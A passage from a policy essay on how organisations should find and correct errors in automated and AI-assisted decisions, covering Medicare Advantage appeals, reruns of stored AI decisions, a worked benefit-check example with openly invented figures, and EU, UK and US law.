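The most likely explanation is that Medicare Advantage insurers concede sooner. They reverse more than 80% of the refusals that patients appeal, compared with about 43% in Indiana, so the cases they forward to the outside reviewer are probably weaker. Automatic referral may encourage insurers to concede doubtful cases before the reviewer sees them, because CMS includes the reviewer's verdicts in its quality ratings of the plans. But the reviewer may also be too deferential to insurers, or the insurers' files may leave out facts that would help the patient. Rechecking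 some of the upheld refusals could show which explanation is right.

Referral also begins too late for most patients, because somebody still has to make the first appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that insurers refused in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The inspector general worried about the refusals that nobody appealed. A better rule would forward all the most serious refusals, appealed or not, and a random sample of the rest.

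Patients who win an appeal may soon have to file another. When an insurer decides to end a nursing facility stay, the patient can appeal to an outside body such as Acentra Health, which covers 29 states. Its *Case Review Connections* reports that 24% of its Medicare Advantage appeals came from repeat notices during the same stay, compared with 10% in traditional Medicare. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing home executive who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times, "winning every time". The executive has a financial interest, since nursing homes earn more from longer stays, but Acentra's figures are consistent with this account. A binding decision should therefore prevent the insurer from refusing again on the same facts.

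### Finding everyone affected and pausing the program

When a reviewer finds a fault that could have affected other people, the organisation should have to look for those people. Staff first need to describe the fault in terms a computer can search for, such as "only a name and a birth date link this claimant to the account". They can then search past decisions, check each match and repay those affected without asking them to apply.

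The agency also needs legal authority to reopen old decisions. Georgia's auditors found workers the state had wrongly refused, but it could not pay many of them. The British test case rule limits repayment when an agency has misread the law. Unless such rules change, an agency may find the people it wronged but be unable to pay them.

A search can take months, so one named official should have the authority to pause the program. That official should have to either pause it or publish reasons for continuing when a written threshold is met, such as ten reports of the same cause in a week or legal advice that a step is probably unlawful. The official will have less reason to wait if engineers can switch off one step, such as the name matching, without stopping every other check.

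### Reproducing an AI decision

With AI, an agency may be unable to find out later what its system did. The supplier may have updated the model, staff may have reworded its instructions, and the records it consulted may have changed. For every decision, the agency should store:

- the data the system received, including any documents it looked up
- the exact version and settings of the model
- the instructions it was given
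- its output, and what staff did with that output

A reviewer can then rerun the decision, changing one thing at a time. If Marian's refusal disappears when the reviewer removes the bank account, the account caused it. If it also disappears when the reviewer adds the account holder's address, the system lacked a fact that would have prevented the mistake. These tests are better evidence than the model's explanation, since a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

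Rerunning a case may not reproduce the original decision, because language models often generate text partly at random. Running the case 20 times would show how much chance affects the result. If the claim is refused in 12 runs and approved in eight, a person should make a new decision. An agency that rents its model also needs a contract that keeps old versions available, or it won't be able to rerun old cases even if it has saved the inputs.

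Records of a decision have to be kept until any dispute about it is over. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Logs kept for only that long could be gone before a hearing at the British benefits tribunal.

A reviewer who can reproduce a decision still needs outside evidence to show whether it was right. A second AI is useful only if the agency has tested it on cases that the first one got wrong. An organisation also needs outside evidence before it launches a system. The US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found that in 2021 the insurer UnitedHealthcare had tested an automated authorisation model that made reviews faster and increased refusals. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed, and an internal committee tentatively approved the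 model a month later. That explanation may have been right, but to check it, doctors who had not seen the model's answer would have to examine the extra refusals.

### Publishing counts

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give specific reasons for refusals and report how often they refuse requests, face appeals and reverse their decisions, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. Percentages alone can mislead, so it helps that Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* also gives the counts. The insurer refused 2,461 non-urgent requests, patients appealed 152 of those refusals, and the insurer reversed 147. The 97% reversal rate therefore applies only to the 6% or so of refusals that patients appealed.

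The results also need to be broken down by type of decision and by who made it. The inspector general found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, refused 14% of nursing facility requests, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97%. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on every request so that it can spot such patterns. KFF reports that CMS is testing more detailed collection in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

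Even detailed appeal figures do not show how often decisions are wrong. California Insider cites a 2022 federal report that found 13% of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reverse a far larger share of the refusals that are appealed, so an organisation should also publish the results of random audits.

Written rulings also help people who have not appealed. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal supports a public website, Traff-iCase, that explains important rulings in plain language, but people with Robodebts had no similar resource.

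### One benefit check under the full design

Suppose an agency uses a language model to look for undeclared savings among 100,000 claimants who each receive £400 a month. The model flags 2,000 people, of whom 1,200 have too much money and 800 do not. Of those 800, 500 share a name and birth date with a richer stranger, as Marian does. The other 300 errors have various causes.

The agency sends each person a notice that identifies the account, and continues their payments for a month. Suppose 480 of the wrongly flagged people and 600 of the correctly flagged people reply. Staff clear 400 of the 480 and none of the 600. They record a cause for each cleared case, and 250 are mistaken identity. The threshold for a pause is ten such cases, so the responsible official stops the name matching within days.

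Next, engineers rerun the stored cases with an instruction to require a matching address as well. This removes 450 of the flags still open. The agency cannot clear them all, because 200 are correct, so staff ask the banks for the account holders' details and then clear 240 of the 250 people who were wrongly flagged.

When the month ends, the agency stops payments to the 1,360 people who are still flagged. It automatically sends an independent reviewer the cases of the 630 who had replied, and the reviewer reverses 25 of the 30 wrong refusals among them. If the reviewer takes more than 30 days to decide a case, payments resume until the decision.

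The other 730 people never replied. Staff investigate a random sample of 100 and find 18 who were entitled to the money. That is too many to ignore, so staff phone or visit the remaining 630 and clear another 90.

| Stage | Cases examined | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the notice | 1,080 | 400 | 400 |
| Search for the same fault | 450 | 240 | 160 |
| Automatic referral | 630 | 25 | 135 |
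| Random audit | 100 | 18 | 117 |
| Contact with everyone else who was silent | 630 | 90 | 27 |

The agency corrects 773 of the 800 errors, or 97%, and 640 of those people never miss a payment. In the earlier attrition example, appeals alone corrected 3.2% of wrong decisions, which would be about 26 people here. All these rates are invented, but the table shows which errors each stage can correct. Without the audit and the calls that followed, 135 people would have stayed wrongly refused, including 130 who had never replied.

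### Cost, fraud, gaming and overload

Suppose staff need half an hour for each reply, 20 minutes for each case in the search, two hours for each referral, four hours for each audited case and one hour for each call or visit. The work takes 2,980 hours and costs about £119,000 at £40 an hour. Stopping payments to the 1,200 ineligible people saves £480,000 a month, so the agency recovers this cost in about a week.

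The cost of review looks harder to justify for small penalties, since two hours at that rate costs £80. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal keeps its costs down by deciding about 80% of cases on documents, without a hearing. Net4Justice's *Dispute resolution through the Fast Online Appeals Management FOAM system* quotes the tribunal as saying that its online system has brought significant savings for councils as well as for itself.

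Giving a month's notice costs more than the staff do. The agency pays £480,000 to people who are not entitled to it, while 640 eligible people avoid losing £256,000. On money alone, the agency would do better to suspend everyone at once. But the agency can try to recover an overpayment later, while a claimant with no savings who misses a month's income may fall behind on rent.

The balance also depends on the flags' accuracy. If 95% were right, the month would cost £760,000 and protect at most 100 people, and a few days' notice with a phone call might be fairer. An agency that wants to act sooner should therefore have to show, through a random audit, that its flags are that accurate.

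Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* notes another concern, that too much information could help people game a system. The agency can limit this risk by disclosing the facts about the person and keeping its detection methods private. Telling Marian which account it found would help a fraudster far less than telling everyone that the program ignores transfers below a certain size. People could also send an empty reply to gain time, but in this design a reply does not extend the month.

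The hardest objection to automatic referral is overload. Acentra Health reports that the appeals it receives rose by 198% from August 2019, while the number of people on Medicare grew by only 10%. POPLA's *Over 100,000 Motorists Appeal Private Parking Charges* reports that Britain's appeals service for private parking charges received a record 107,000 appeals in 2025. Automatic referral would add to such numbers, and most of the extra cases would be correct refusals, as 600 of the 630 forwarded cases were in the example.

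Organisations create some of this load themselves, though. Almost a quarter of Acentra's Medicare Advantage appeals followed repeat notices, so insurers could reduce the number of appeals by sending fewer repeat notices. The order of the stages also affects the load. The agency in the example searched for the common fault before referring cases, so the reviewer did not have to discover the same mistaken identity 50 times.

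### What the law requires now

Current laws mostly give the affected person a right to contest a decision. Some also contain a route that could lead to system correction.

| Law | What the person gets | Possible route to system correction |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and contest the decision | A regulator can order changes to the processing |
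| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (UK) | Much the same, plus information about the decision | Ministers can add safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 85 (EU) | A right to complain to a regulator | The regulator may investigate the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | An explanation | None |
| Tribunal reforms (Australia) | A fresh, binding decision | The tribunal can tell ministers about systemic problems |
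| Medicare Advantage appeal rules (US) | Automatic independent review after a failed appeal | Quality ratings and federal audits |
| State medical review (US) | Binding independent review on request | Published results in a few states |

None of these provisions requires an organisation to look for other people with the same problem. The routes in the last column depend on a regulator, minister or auditor choosing to act, so they count as outside pressure.

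Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO has said the Article's safeguards "cannot be token gestures", but a decision can fall outside the Article if a person approves it. HMRC, for example, said its staff had made every decision to suspend Child Benefit. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), public-sector guidance on human review, points out that other laws may still require human review and transparency in such cases.

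Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows more solely automated decisions but still restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records. It defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement, so a clerk's approval of matches without looking at them might not count as involvement. The ICO describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. When the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it was still consulting on its guidance, which will feed into a statutory code.

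A right to challenge decisions does little if organisations do not offer it. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight and did not consistently let candidates challenge the results. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* describes statutory rules for handling data protection complaints that organisations have also had to follow since 19 June 2026, but someone still has to suspect a problem before they complain.

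The British Act gives ministers an unusually flexible power to add safeguards by regulation and to set out how and when organisations must provide them. They could use it to introduce deadlines or automatic referral without a new Act. Arguably, they could also require an organisation to recheck a person's case when someone else's challenge reveals a fault that affected both.

The EU has postponed much of its AI Act. Most duties for high-risk uses, which include decisions about public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date did not move. Articles 85 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only when the system is high-risk,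 and the EU also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Under the postponed duties, a provider that learns its high-risk system breaks the Act will have to fix, disable or withdraw it, which is one half of system correction. This would not repay anyone, and a system could comply with the Act while applying an outdated benefits rule. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them, with separate rules for public authorities.

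In American health insurance, individuals have stronger remedies, but insurers face little pressure to fix the systems behind the refusals. In New York, reviewers overturned 38% of appealed refusals in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, so years of reversals have not obviously improved insurers' first decisions. Federal auditors keep finding faults in how Medicare plans handle appeals. Yet their latest report lists only about $1.54 million in penalties, mostly for other failings, according to the American Hospital Association. CMS did not say whether it agreed with the inspector general's recommendation to address any breakdowns in insurers' first reviews of nursing facility requests.

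The British rules on payment protection insurance, which banks challenged in court, come closest to a duty to search for others affected by the same error, but they only required firms to consider compensating customers who had not complained. A rule for automated decisions could require compensation for such people whenever a reviewer traces an error to the program instead of to one person's file.
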